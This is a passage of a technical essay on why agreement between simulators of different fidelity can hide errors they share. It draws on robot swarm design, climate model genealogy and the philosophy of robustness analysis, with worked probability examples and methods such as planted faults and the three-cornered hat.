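Before this test, *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* had already compared design methods by evaluating their controllers on a pseudo-reality with changed noise settings. It cites earlier research as showing that the size of the drop in performance indicates how well a controller will transfer to real robots. The later evidence from the 1,021 controllers gives little support for drawing strong conclusions from small differences in the paper's comparisons of methods that assemble controllers from similar parts.

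None of these tests measures how well the gap itself works as a predictor. Ligot and Birattari used M_B's score to predict the real score, and only suggest comparing M_B's score with the design model's as a sign of robustness. IRIDIA's *DS1* (2022), the study's public data set, now makes a test of the gap possible, because it contains the scores from the design model, M_B, 1,380 random models and the real robots.

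### Why being different was enough

M_B may predict better simply because it is closer to reality. If so, controllers designed on M_B should do better on the robots. Ligot and Birattari designed 80 new controllers, half on each model, and ran each on 20 robots. The table gives the average drop from simulated to real score.

| Design method | Designed on the original model | Designed on M_B |
|---|---|---|
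| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

The differences between the columns are well within the margins of error, and the controllers designed on M_B did no better in reality. This shows that M_B's predictions were useful only for controllers that a search had not fitted to M_B. M_B may still be more accurate, since a search can exploit an accurate model too. An engineer who adds the second simulator's score to the search objective therefore needs a third simulator, or a real trial, for the final check.

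Tests on the real robots support the overfitting explanation. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of evolving neural networks, and a controller that wanders at random, on five missions. In simulation, every method easily beat the random walk. On the robots, the evolved networks did only marginally better than the random walk, and the differences between the methods disappeared. The random walk scored about the same in simulation and on the robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for a controller that hadn't been optimized in it. This comparison somewhat overstates the simulator's accuracy, since random wandering doesn't need precise movement or sensing.

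Hasselmann and colleagues think that friction was one cause of the failures. Real robots got stuck against walls and each other, while simulated ones slid past. M_B changes only the noise, so its robots also slide past, yet many of the controllers that failed scored low in it. This is probably because those controllers relied on finely coordinated movement, which extra noise disrupts as effectively as friction does. A second simulator can therefore expose a fragile plan even if it doesn't model what will make the plan fail in reality.

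Changing the simulator's settings helped with the swarms but hardly at all with the genetic circuits. In the circuit study, the main fault was an effect missing from the cheap simulator, so a design that slows the cell's growth scores well there whatever the parameters are. Larger changes don't reliably help either. Across the random swarm models, a model's accuracy had almost no correlation with how far its noise settings were from the original ones. Changing the noise can expose a controller that needs low-noise sensors, but a robot that gains speed from a broken joint may travel just as far with noisy sensors.

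## Errors that both levels share

Robots slide past walls in both versions of the swarm simulator, so a controller that depended on sliding would score well in both and then fail in reality. A gap between the two scores can reveal an error only to the extent that the models don't share it.

### How the shared error cancels

Split each model's error into a part that both models have and a part of its own:

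$$c(x) = r(x) + s(x) + a(x), \qquad h(x) = r(x) + s(x) + b(x).$$

Here s is the shared error, and a and b are the private errors of the cheap and the expensive model. Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$g(x) = a(x) - b(x).$$

The shared error s cancels out, so the gap can be zero for any value of s. In the earlier example of two simulators with the same faulty joint solver, s is 5 metres and both private errors are zero, so the gap is zero.

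A single plan's errors can be split into shared and private parts in more than one way. If the cheap model is off by 5 metres and the expensive one by 3, the shared error could be 3, with a private error of 2 in the cheap model, or it could be 4, with private errors of 1 and −1. Across many plans, the split has a definite meaning if s, a and b vary independently of each other and of r, because the variance of s is then the covariance between the two models' errors.

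### What agreement does to the estimate

Suppose that the true value r, the shared error s, and the private errors a (cheap) and b (expensive) are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances 1, 0.25, 1 and 0.25. A cheap score is r + s + a, so its variance is 2.25. If a plan has a cheap score of 3 and no expensive run, the expected value of each component is the score times that component's share of the variance. The expected true value is 3 × 1/2.25 = 1.33, the expected private error is also 1.33, and the expected shared error is 0.33. The score is therefore 1.67 too high on average, and the shared error makes up 20% of that excess.

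Now the engineer runs the expensive model, and it gives 3 as well. Both scores are measurements of the sum r + s, whose variance is 1.25. Weighting each score and the prior by its precision gives

$$E[r+s] = \frac{1 \times 3 + 4 \times 3}{0.8 + 1 + 4} = 2.59.$$

Neither score contains information about how the sum divides between the true value r and the shared error s, so their estimates split it in proportion to their variances, four to one. This gives 2.07 for r and 0.52 for s.

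Adding more levels with the same shared error, and otherwise only private errors, would eventually determine r + s exactly. The last row below assumes that r + s = 3.

| Evidence | Expected true value | Expected shared error | Shared part of the overestimate | Standard deviation of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 20% | 0.75 |
| c = 3 and h = 3 | 2.07 | 0.52 | 56% | 0.56 |
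| Unlimited further levels | 2.40 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.45 |

Agreement raises the plan's expected true value from 1.33 to 2.07, but more of the remaining overestimate is now error that both models share, which comparing them cannot detect. If the expensive score had been 1 instead of 3, leaving a gap of 2, the expected shared error would have been 0.24, about half what it is when the scores agree.

This calculation requires the four variances. The engineer can estimate the variances of the private errors, a and b, by running both simulators on ordinary plans, because under these assumptions the covariance of the gap with c is the variance of a, and its covariance with h is minus the variance of b. The covariance between c and h gives only the sum of the variances of r and s, which is 1.25. An engineer who assumed no shared error would fit the simulator data equally well but would estimate the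 plan's true value at 2.59 instead of 2.07.

Only real trials can separate the total into its parts. Estimating the variance of s with a standard error half as large as the variance itself would take about 44 noise-free trials of randomly chosen plans.

### Why penalizing gaps favours shared errors

Consider a search that maximizes the cheap score minus the size of the gap. In terms of the components, it maximizes

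$$r + s + a - |a - b|.$$

When the two models' private errors, a and b, are equal for a plan, raising a by one metre leaves this score unchanged because the penalty cancels the increase. Raising b by one metre lowers the score by a metre. Raising the shared error s by one metre raises the score by a metre, just as an extra metre of real walking would. The penalty removes the reward for private errors, so any further gain must come from real improvement in the plan or from errors that both models make.

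The normal example shows how much this matters. Suppose a search picks the plan with the best cheap score, either from all of a million plans or from only the tenth with the smallest gaps.

| Rule | Winner's cheap score | True value | Shared error | Shared part of the overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cheap score | 7.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Highest cheap score among the smallest gaps | 5.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 55% |

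Limiting the gap here produces a better winning plan with a less inflated score. The shared error still grows slightly, because the search now selects plans almost entirely by r + s.

A rare shared fault can be a worse problem than normally distributed errors, which keep the ratio of true merit to shared error at four to one however strongly the search selects for high scores. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that neither model has errors of its own, and that one plan in 10,000 triggers a shared fault that adds 6 to both scores. The gap between the two scores is then zero for every plan, including the faulty ones. Among plans that score above 5, faulty plans outnumber sound ones by about 290 to 1, and the faulty plans have an average true value of about 0.3.

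Penalizing disagreement between the simulators can also remove a useful warning. Without the penalty, the search will often return a plan that exploits an error only the cheap simulator has, and the engineer learns of the problem when the expensive simulator gives the plan a low score. With the penalty, the search may instead return a plan that exploits an error both simulators share, and the engineer sees two matching high scores.

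### Where shared errors come from

Two fluid simulations on different grids usually solve the same equations. Averaging the equations of a turbulent flow over time leaves terms for the average effect of the eddies, which the averaged equations can't determine. Engineers approximate these terms with a formula called a *closure*. Refining the grid doesn't make the closure more accurate.

Climate models have the same difficulty, because clouds and small ocean eddies fit inside a single grid cell. Modellers represent their average effect with formulas called *parameterizations*. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases* (Brown, Bischof and colleagues, 2026), a preprint reviewing the errors of global climate models, lists deficient parameterizations as one of several causes of errors in simulated sea surface temperature.

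Robot simulators can share a mistake about the robot itself. Many of them read its dimensions, masses and joints from a description file in a standard format. If the file gives a leg the wrong length or mass, every engine that loads it will simulate the wrong robot. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis's experiment with a damaged six-legged robot is an extreme case, since the simulated robot was undamaged. A second physics engine simulating the same undamaged robot might well have confirmed a gait that relied on a broken leg.

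Two simulators can also share an error because they reuse the same code. The same group's program for legged robots was originally a wrapper around the Bullet physics engine, and the group later switched it to another engine, ODE. The program also simulates the robots' servo motors. Comparing the two versions would test one engine against the other, but it would not reveal an error in a servo model that both versions used.

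Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three engines (ODE, Bullet and Dart). None was notably more accurate than the others, and controllers from all three failed to transfer properly to real robots. This suggests shared errors, but they don't report how closely the engines agreed with each other, so the three may have failed in different ways. If two engines both leave out air resistance, for example, that omission can't make their results differ.

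Sometimes one level supplies the other's inputs, as in the genetic-circuit study, where Flynn's growth-burden level takes the signal arriving at each gate from the cheap simulator. Other cheap models are fitted to the expensive one. The fine-tuned neural networks in Singh's study of legged robots learned from a hand-built physics model, for example. For a model of this kind,

$$c(x) = h(x) + \text{fitting error},$$

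so all of the expensive model's error is shared. A small gap then shows that the fit is good at that plan, which says nothing about whether the physics model is right there.

Finally, both levels may use the same mistaken scoring rule. Lehman and colleagues describe early experiments in which Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast over the ground. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over instead of walking. The physics was sound, so a more accurate simulator would have given the towers a high score too. This counts as an error only if r measures what the experimenter wanted, which was locomotion, rather than the score that a plan would earn in reality. A real trial scored by the same rule wouldn't reveal the error either, although anyone watching would notice it.

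### Evidence from climate models

These cases show that both levels can share an error, but not how often they do. Climate science has better evidence on shared errors. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), institutions run the same experiments on dozens of different models, so researchers can compare the results with each other and with observations. The models don't form a ranking from least to most compute-intensive, and no search uses them to choose plans, so these comparisons can't show how often a search would exploit a shared error.

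In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) note that research groups read the same literature, borrow ideas and parameterizations, evaluate their models on the same data sets, and even reuse sections of each other's code. Some models with different names are nearly duplicates.

Researchers first traced these relationships from the models' output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, grouped models by how temperature or rainfall varied over space and time in *control simulations*, which hold outside influences such as greenhouse gases constant. Models were strongly similar if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, repeated the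 analysis for the next generation of models. These agreed better with observations than the old ones, and the poorest models were gone. But most were closely tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models, so the new models were not independent of the old ones or of each other.

*Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) sorts climate models into 12 main families based on their code for atmospheric physics, which researchers think contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity (how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles). According to *Eos*, the family tree covers 167 models, of which 114 took part in CMIP phases 3, 5 and 6. Models in the same family often had similar climate properties. When Kuma and colleagues reweighted the models to correct for shared ancestry, part of the difference in sensitivity between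 CMIP5 and CMIP6 disappeared, so some of the apparent change between the two generations came from which families had contributed the most models.

Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Boé, who counted how many whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice) each pair of climate models had in common. Sharing even one component made two models' results measurably closer, and no component mattered more than the others. Boé used version numbers to judge whether components were identical, and treated versions 4 and 4.5 of a land model as the same. Modelling centres probably don't number their versions consistently, so the count is approximate.

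### Similar results and similar errors

Two models can give similar output because both are right, so similarity doesn't prove that they share an error. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, which are so well established that sharing them hardly counts as dependence between models. Shared parts matter when observations constrain them only loosely, as with the treatment of clouds.

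A better test compares the models' errors instead of their output. In *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*, Brands measured how well CMIP5 and CMIP6 models reproduce recurring regional weather patterns, mapped each model's errors, and correlated the maps. The correlations were comparatively strong between models with similar atmospheric components. These models share a substantial error s, and comparing two of them would miss it.

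Averaging many models gives another test. If n models have independent errors with a variance of 1, the error of their average has a variance of 1/n and shrinks towards zero. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance is instead

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

If the errors of 30 models have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average error is 0.23 times that of a single model's error. The ratio would be 0.03 if the errors were independent. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring the ratio below 0.2. In 2010, Knutti and colleagues found that the average of the CMIP3 climate models did not appear to converge on the observations as they added models.

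Abramowitz and colleagues explain why shared faults may not be the only reason that averaging climate models leaves some error. The observed climate is one outcome of a chaotic system, and even a perfect model would produce a different sequence of warm and cold years. If the observations and the models are all independent draws from one distribution, subtracting the same observations from every model gives each pair of errors a correlation of 0.5, even though no model has a fault. As more models are averaged, the squared error of the average then falls toward half that of a single model, but no further. Long-term averages reduce this effect but may not remove it, since some natural variation could last for many decades. The failure to converge is therefore weaker evidence of shared faults than the correlations that Brands found, because those were stronger between models with related components,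 and chance in the observations wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Errors that survived better models

A second model with a finer grid and more processes may still share some of the first model's errors, so the two may not disagree everywhere the first is wrong. Brown and colleagues report that models in later CMIP phases have finer resolution, extend higher into the atmosphere and include more components. These advances have reduced many errors, but many others remain in the ocean, atmosphere, land and ice.

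Sea surface temperature is the clearest example of a shared error. CMIP climate models are too warm in the southeast and northeast Pacific, the southeast Atlantic and parts of the Southern Ocean, and too cold in the North Atlantic, the northwest Pacific and the Arabian Sea.

| Region | Error | Causes that Brown and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern tropical oceans | Too warm | Too little vertical mixing, weak winds, wrong cloud cover |
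| Southern Ocean | Too warm | Wrong clouds and Atlantic overturning circulation |
| North Atlantic | Too cold | Weak overturning, which carries too little heat north |
| Arabian Sea | Too cold | Winds that are too strong |

The Southern Ocean error has persisted through several generations of climate models. If an older model were the cheap level and a newer one the expensive level, the persistent part of the warming error would cancel when the two were compared. Researchers know about the error because they have measured the ocean's temperature, not because the models disagreed.

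The climate of 2100 can't be measured yet, so researchers often test their methods on the models themselves. In a *model-as-truth* experiment, they remove one model from the set and treat its output as the real climate. They use its simulated past to weight or select the remaining models, then check whether this improves the prediction of its simulated future. The removed model plays the same role as the pseudo-reality in the swarm tests. Abramowitz and colleagues consider success in such a test necessary but not sufficient, because biases common to all the models make them agree with each other better than they agree with observations.

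The test can still rule out bad methods. In one set of experiments, choosing models by how well they matched average air temperatures between 1956 and 2013 also improved predictions for the rest of the 21st century. Choosing them by temperature trends instead improved the fit to the past but not the predictions.

Climate researchers look for *emergent constraints*, which are relationships across models between something measurable today and something unknown about the future. Such a relationship may be an accident of one set of models, so they check whether it also holds in the next generation. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) cautions that this test is weaker if modelling centres keep much of their old code. It suggests the test may be stronger for clouds, because many centres were developing new cloud schemes and so carried little of that code from the CMIP5 generation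 into CMIP6. How independent a second model is therefore depends on what is being tested, since a new cloud scheme provides a fresh check on clouds but not on an unchanged ocean component.

### Allowing for dependence

Choosing the models that best match observations doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Herger and others in which choosing models by performance alone sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random. This is probably because several of the best performers were closely related, so their errors didn't average out.

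For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, with two exceptions. They leave out near-copies that different institutions submitted, and they keep more than one model from the same institution if the models take significantly different approaches. In CMIP5 this rule gave results close to those of more detailed methods. They expect it to work less well as institutions copy or jointly develop more of their models.

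Statistical models can include the dependence between simulators. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) fits Gaussian processes to maps of model output and observations, together with a covariance matrix that measures how closely the models depend on each other. This avoids an assumption made by Ji and colleagues, whose prior treats the simulators at the bottom of their graph as independent.

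A matrix of pairwise differences between climate models' outputs can show that two models resemble each other more than they resemble a third, but not that all three have the same error. If every model is too warm by two degrees, their outputs are the same as those of accurate models on a planet two degrees warmer, and we need temperature measurements to distinguish the two cases.

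## When agreement between models counts as evidence

In the example with normally distributed errors, a second matching score raised a plan's expected true value from 1.33 to 2.07. That calculation took the size of the shared error as given, but in practice the engineer doesn't know it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how much agreement between imperfect models is worth. They call a result *robust* if several different models or experiments produce it, and the search for such results *robustness analysis*.

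### Independent lies

Biologists simplify their models because a faithful model of an ecological system might need a hundred equations, and some of its parameters would take a lifetime to measure. They then can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposes treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models still give similar results, that would suggest the results don't depend on any one model's simplifications.

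One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model had a few distinct environments and his second had a continuous range, and their results agreed. But both relied on the assumption that populations move towards the best available outcome, and neither included genetics. Levins therefore added a third model that included a gene with two variants, and it gave a similar result.

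He also gave an example of agreement that misleads. Two standard models imply that a species with a higher growth rate will have a smaller average population. Levins traced this to a feature of both models that nobody had intended, which is that a higher growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. He noted that adding predators to the simpler model can reverse the result. If ρ is the growth rate, K the number of animals the habitat can support and p the rate at which predators remove them, the population x follows

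$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \rho x\,\frac{K-x}{K} - p x$$

and settles at K(1 − p/ρ). With K = 100 and p = 0.1, doubling the growth rate from 0.5 to 1 raises the population from 80 to 90. The first two models had agreed because they shared an artefact.

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out how the philosopher William Wimsatt tried to explain the value of independence. If n methods each mislead with probability p, and they fail independently, all of them mislead together with probability pⁿ. Two independent simulators that are each wrong about 10% of plans would both be wrong about 1%, and three would all be wrong about 0.1%.

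These figures assume that the simulators' errors are independent. Suppose instead that a fault common to all the simulators affects 5% of plans, and that independent private faults bring each simulator's total error rate to 10%. Two simulators will then both be wrong on about 5.3% of plans, and adding more simulators with the same common fault cannot bring the share that all of them get wrong below 5%.

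### An objection and a reply

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that robustness seemed to offer a way to confirm claims without observing anything. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out their argument. If we know that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. If we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing.

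Agreement between two simulators can be evidence even though neither is exactly true, because a score only has to be accurate enough. Suppose an engineer knew that, for every plan, at least one of the simulators was within half a metre of reality. If both gave a plan a score of 10 metres, the real distance would have to be between 9.5 and 10.5 metres. But the engineer can't establish that one simulator is always this accurate by comparing the two with each other.

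Levins (1993) replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that the two had misread the purpose of the method. Each model consists of a common core C and a variable part V. If C implies a result when combined with every admissible V, then C implies the result by itself. Biologists use observation to choose the core and the plausible alternatives for V, and again to test the core's predictions. Agreement between the models shows only that the result depends on the core, so we also need a reason to believe the core before we believe the result.

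Weisberg illustrates this with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average ratio of predators to prey is

$$\frac{\rho b}{m},$$

where ρ is now the growth rate of the prey, b the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and m the predators' death rate. A pesticide that kills both species lowers ρ and raises m, so the ratio falls and the prey gain on the predators. If the habitat also limits the number of prey to K, the ratio becomes ρb/m − ρ/(aK), where a is the capture rate. With ρ = 1, b = m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and K = 100, the two ratios are 1.00 and 0.90. A pesticide that changes ρ to 0.8 and m to 0.7 reduces them to 0.57 and 0.49. The effect of the pesticide is robust, but the simplest model also predicts that the populations will oscillate for ever, and that prediction disappears once the habitat limits the prey.

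A robust theorem, in Weisberg's sense, is a conditional statement that if the structure the models share is present, then, other things being equal, the result follows. To apply it, we have to know that the structure exists in the world.

For the robot, the core might be the equations of motion, the joint solver and the file that describes the robot, and the variable part might be the time step. If the controller makes the simulated robot travel 10 metres whichever time step is used, that result follows from the core. If the joint solver is faulty, the result is wrong for the real robot even though it follows correctly from the core.

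### Climate models that agree

In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether agreement between climate models makes a prediction likely to be true, should greatly increase scientists' confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She found that the arguments for all three claims failed for interesting predictions from the climate models of the time, though she thought such arguments had better prospects in some other fields.

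*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) defends agreement as evidence under stricter conditions. The models must share a causal factor, their common result must match observations, and the parts in which they differ must each have independent support. Its example is the warming of the 20th century, with greenhouse gases as the shared factor.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because models' agreement about 20th-century warming can be checked against thermometer records, but their agreement about the climate of 2100 can't be checked yet. Robot designers are better placed than climate scientists because they can build some of the designs on which their simulators agree and count how often the simulators were right.

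### Schupbach's test

Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong requirement, because scientists' best examples of robustness don't meet it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, and saw the same motion. These experiments shared the water, the lighting and the microscope, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. Testing minerals was still valuable because it ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause of the motion.

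On Schupbach's account, a further agreeing result supports a hypothesis when five conditions hold:

1. Earlier methods have already produced the result.
2. The favoured hypothesis explains this, but so does a rival.
3. The two compete, either because they can't both be true or because accepting one leaves the other with nothing to explain.
4. A new method would very probably produce the result if the favoured hypothesis were true, and very probably fail to produce it if the rival were true.
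5. The new method produces the result.

The fourth condition is the most important. A method can resemble the earlier ones in almost every way and still be a good test, provided it differs in a respect that would matter if the rival explanation were true.

Schupbach derives how much the favoured hypothesis gains. Let T be that hypothesis, U everything that is neither T nor the named rival, E the earlier results and A the new agreement. When T and the rival exclude each other, his formula rearranges to

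$$\Pr(T \mid E, A) \approx \frac{\Pr(T \mid E)}{\Pr(T \mid E) + \Pr(U \mid E)\,\Pr(A \mid U, E)}.$$

Ruling out the rival explanation makes T more probable. The explanations in U remain, and those that also predicted the agreement become more probable by the same factor as T.

### The test applied to a plan

Suppose a controller covers 10 metres in the cheap simulator, and the engineer assigns each possible reason the probability in the first column below. The engineer then reruns the controller with a finer time step, runs it in an engine that has a different joint solver but loads the same description file, and finally weighs the robot's parts and compares them with the file. Each of these three checks has a 95% chance of a reassuring result if the true explanation predicts one, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

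| Explanation of the score | After the cheap run | Finer time step agrees | Other engine agrees | Weights match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot really walks that far | 50% | 68% | 80% | 89% |
| Time-step error | 28% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Faulty joint solver | 10% | 14% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Wrong masses in the file | 7% | 10% | 11% | 0.7% |
| Something not on the list | 5% | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Agreement at the finer time step nearly rules out time-step error, but it makes the faulty joint solver and the wrong masses more probable, because agreement was expected under both. Similarly, a finer grid in a fluid simulation can rule out grid error, but not errors in the turbulence formula, the assumed inflow or the scoring rule. The table also shows why the simplest check may be the best one. Once wrong masses are the leading rival explanation, weighing the parts tests it better than running a third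 physics engine that reads the same file.

The probability in the last row, which covers unlisted explanations, only grows. If every listed rival were excluded and the unlisted explanations always predicted agreement, the probability of real walking would reach 50/55, or 91%, and further agreement would not raise it. Schupbach's criterion can identify a good test of a rival explanation only after someone has thought of that rival.

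Agreement between a coarse grid and a finer one rules out grid error only if that error would have made their scores differ noticeably. In the earlier example, the coarse cells were only 1.1 times as wide as the fine ones, and the scores nearly matched even though the grid error was large. Agreement was therefore likely whether the error was large or small. Agreement is also not further evidence if the search selected for it. A search that penalizes gaps between scores will choose a plan with a small gap whether or not the plan exploits a fault the models share.

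Dethier argues in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement is a reliable sign of confirmation only when the hypotheses under consideration exclude each other, and that critics have wrongly blamed the models. "The robot walks" and "the joints add energy" don't exclude each other, since a robot could walk 7 metres and gain another 3 from the added energy. An engineer can make the hypotheses exclusive by defining them in terms of distance, for example "at least 9 metres in reality" and "less than 9, because the joints add energy".

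If the new method doesn't reproduce the result, that is also informative, as Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) stress for models in general in *Robustness analysis*. Schupbach mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure seen in early electron micrographs of bacteria. It appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created it.

### Fitting a discrepancy to real observations

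The direct way to estimate an error that the models share is to fit a discrepancy term to real observations, as the 2001 calibration model does. The correction applies only to plans similar to those the robot has tried, and it relies on the error varying smoothly and the measurements being accurate.

Real data can be very scarce. Kersting and Kohler describe a device for damping vibrations in a beam, for which only ten built copies were available. Another data point would have required manufacturing a new spring element and measuring five of its properties. Even a correction that is linear in those five properties has six coefficients to estimate from ten observations.

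In other cases the data are plentiful but narrow. Spitieris and Steinsland fit a simple model of the circulation to a patient's blood pressure and blood flow to estimate properties of the arteries that doctors can't measure directly. Sensors can supply many readings, but all of them come from one patient while the patient was in a particular state. Likewise, a camera may record a robot's position a thousand times in one trial, but the trial tests only one plan.

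### The three-cornered hat

With three simulators, an engineer can estimate how much private error each one has without any real data. The method is known as the *three-cornered hat*, and its classic use is comparing atomic clocks when no perfect clock exists. Let t(x) be the score from a third simulator. As before, a and b are the private errors of the cheap and expensive simulators, and let d be the private error of the third. If all three also share an error s, then

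$$c - h = a - b, \qquad c - t = a - d, \qquad h - t = b - d.$$

Both r and s have dropped out of every difference. If the private errors are uncorrelated, the variance of each difference across plans is the sum of two private variances. Three equations then determine three unknowns, and the solution for the cheap simulator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = \tfrac12\left[\mathrm{Var}(c-h) + \mathrm{Var}(c-t) - \mathrm{Var}(h-t)\right].$$

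Swapping the letters gives the formulas for the other two. This example uses private variances of 1 for the cheap simulator, 0.25 for the expensive one and 0.5 for the third, and a shared error with variance 0.25. The table shows the results for three choices of the third score.

| Third score | Var(c − h) | Var(c − t) | Var(h − t) | Variance assigned to the third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulator that has the shared error | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
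| A simulator that lacks it | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noise-free real trials | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In every row the formula assigns a variance of 1.00 to the cheap simulator and 0.25 to the expensive one, although their total errors have variances of 1.25 and 0.50. In the first row the formula doesn't detect the shared error. In the second row it detects the error but attributes it to the third simulator, which appears less accurate than it is because it lacks the error that the other two share. An engineer who discarded the third simulator for disagreeing with the others would lose the best available check on them.

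The last row, where reality is the third corner, makes the method useful. The variance that the formula assigns to reality is then the variance of the shared error plus that of any measurement noise, which the engineer has to subtract. But this variance is an average over plans. A shared fault that adds 6 metres to one plan in 10,000 contributes only 0.0036 square metres, so the method would miss it even with perfect measurements.

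### Changing the structure of the model

Another approach is to build the simulators differently so that they share fewer errors. For example, if a controller scores 10 in an engine that treats joints as constraints, where joints can separate, and 10 again in one that uses joint angles, where they can't, then separating joints don't explain the score. A simulator fitted to recordings of the real robot would test for other errors, such as wrong masses in the robot's description file, as long as it wasn't built from that file.

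This assumes that the developers made different choices in the part of the simulator that contains the fault, and that the new simulator is accurate enough to reproduce a sound plan's score. Suppose a crude engine reproduces a sound controller's score only 40% of the time and a faulty one's 5% of the time. Agreement then multiplies the odds in favour of the controller by 8, compared with 19 for the checks in the earlier table. Disagreement is much less informative, since it occurs with 60% of sound controllers and 95% of faulty ones.

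An engineer who can swap parts within one program can vary them systematically. Flynn's ensembles of genetic-circuit simulators changed only the parameters, and their spread was almost useless as a warning. An ensemble can also vary structure by including versions with different kinds of joint, contact and friction, each run at several parameter values. Suppose one controller has the following averages.

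| | Constant friction | Friction that varies with speed |
|---|---|---|
| Joints as constraints | 10.0 m | 9.8 m |
| Joints as angles | 6.1 m | 6.0 m |

Changing the joints reduces the distance the robot travels by nearly 4 metres, while changing the friction has almost no effect. This traces the problem to the joints, and a single gap between two unrelated simulators can't do that. In Levins's terms, the joints have moved from the core, which every version shares, to the variable part. The spread of an ensemble doesn't reflect errors in the core, so it is at best a lower limit on the uncertainty.

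### Planting errors

An engineer can test a check by planting a known fault and seeing whether the check finds it. The original expensive simulator stands in for reality, so the true value of every plan is known. The engineer might alter a copy of the cheap simulator so that its joints return 10% more energy than they absorb, run the search in that copy, and compare the winning plan's scores. The search has to be rerun because the check needs to catch plans that exploit the fault. If it catches the fault in all of 30 independent searches, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of such cases.

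Planting the same fault in copies of both simulators shows whether it cancels. Even with identical code, it may not. If the faulty joint adds 6 metres at a long time step and 2 metres at a short one, the simulators' results will still differ by 4 metres. If the fault does cancel, the engineer can try other checks on the planted fault, such as comparing the robot's energy with the energy its motors supplied. A faulty joint would produce surplus energy and walking would not, so this check passes Schupbach's test. It also needs only one simulator.

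Software testers also use planted faults to estimate how many genuine ones remain. If a review finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 4 genuine ones, it has presumably found 80% of the genuine faults too, so there were about 5 in total and about 1 remains. This assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful because somebody had already thought of the planted ones.

### Spending real trials where the models agree

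Much therefore depends on real trials, but they are few, and each covers only the plan tried. In the earlier example, one plan in 10,000 triggers a shared fault that adds 6 to both scores, so 20 trials of randomly chosen plans have a 0.2% chance of including such a plan.

The engineer can test a plan that scores above 5 in both simulators instead of choosing one at random. Nearly all such plans are faulty, because the search has already gathered faulty plans among the high scorers, so a single trial would have a more than 99% chance of exposing the fault. These trials are also most likely to find the most harmful faults. If the fault added only 1 to the scores, about 1% of the plans above 5 would be faulty. A trial would then probably miss the fault, but the search would also be unlikely to pick a faulty plan.

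The trials should go to high-scoring plans that behave differently from each other. The last generation of a search may consist of near copies of one gait, and testing five of them gives little more evidence than testing one.

A plan chosen for its high scores will usually fall short of them, so a disappointing result is not always a sign of a fault. In the normal example, a plan that scores 3 on both simulators has an expected true value of 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A real value of 2 would be unremarkable, but 0.3 would be more than three standard deviations below the expected value, and the engineer should look for a fault that both simulators share. After repairing it, the engineer has to search again and test the new top-scoring plan.

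These trials are a poor sample for estimating the average error that the models share, because the search selected the plans. But testing only one plan is less of a problem for deciding what to build. If the engineer intends to release the plan that the robot has just carried out, there is no need to extrapolate to other plans.

The engineer still has to extrapolate from a trial when the plan is a policy that will be used in situations the trial didn't include, or when the real floor is more slippery than the laboratory floor. Extrapolation is also necessary when a plan can't be tried without committing to it. The engineer can then test only part of the plan or a smaller version of it, and has to rely on a model to predict the full plan's results from that test.
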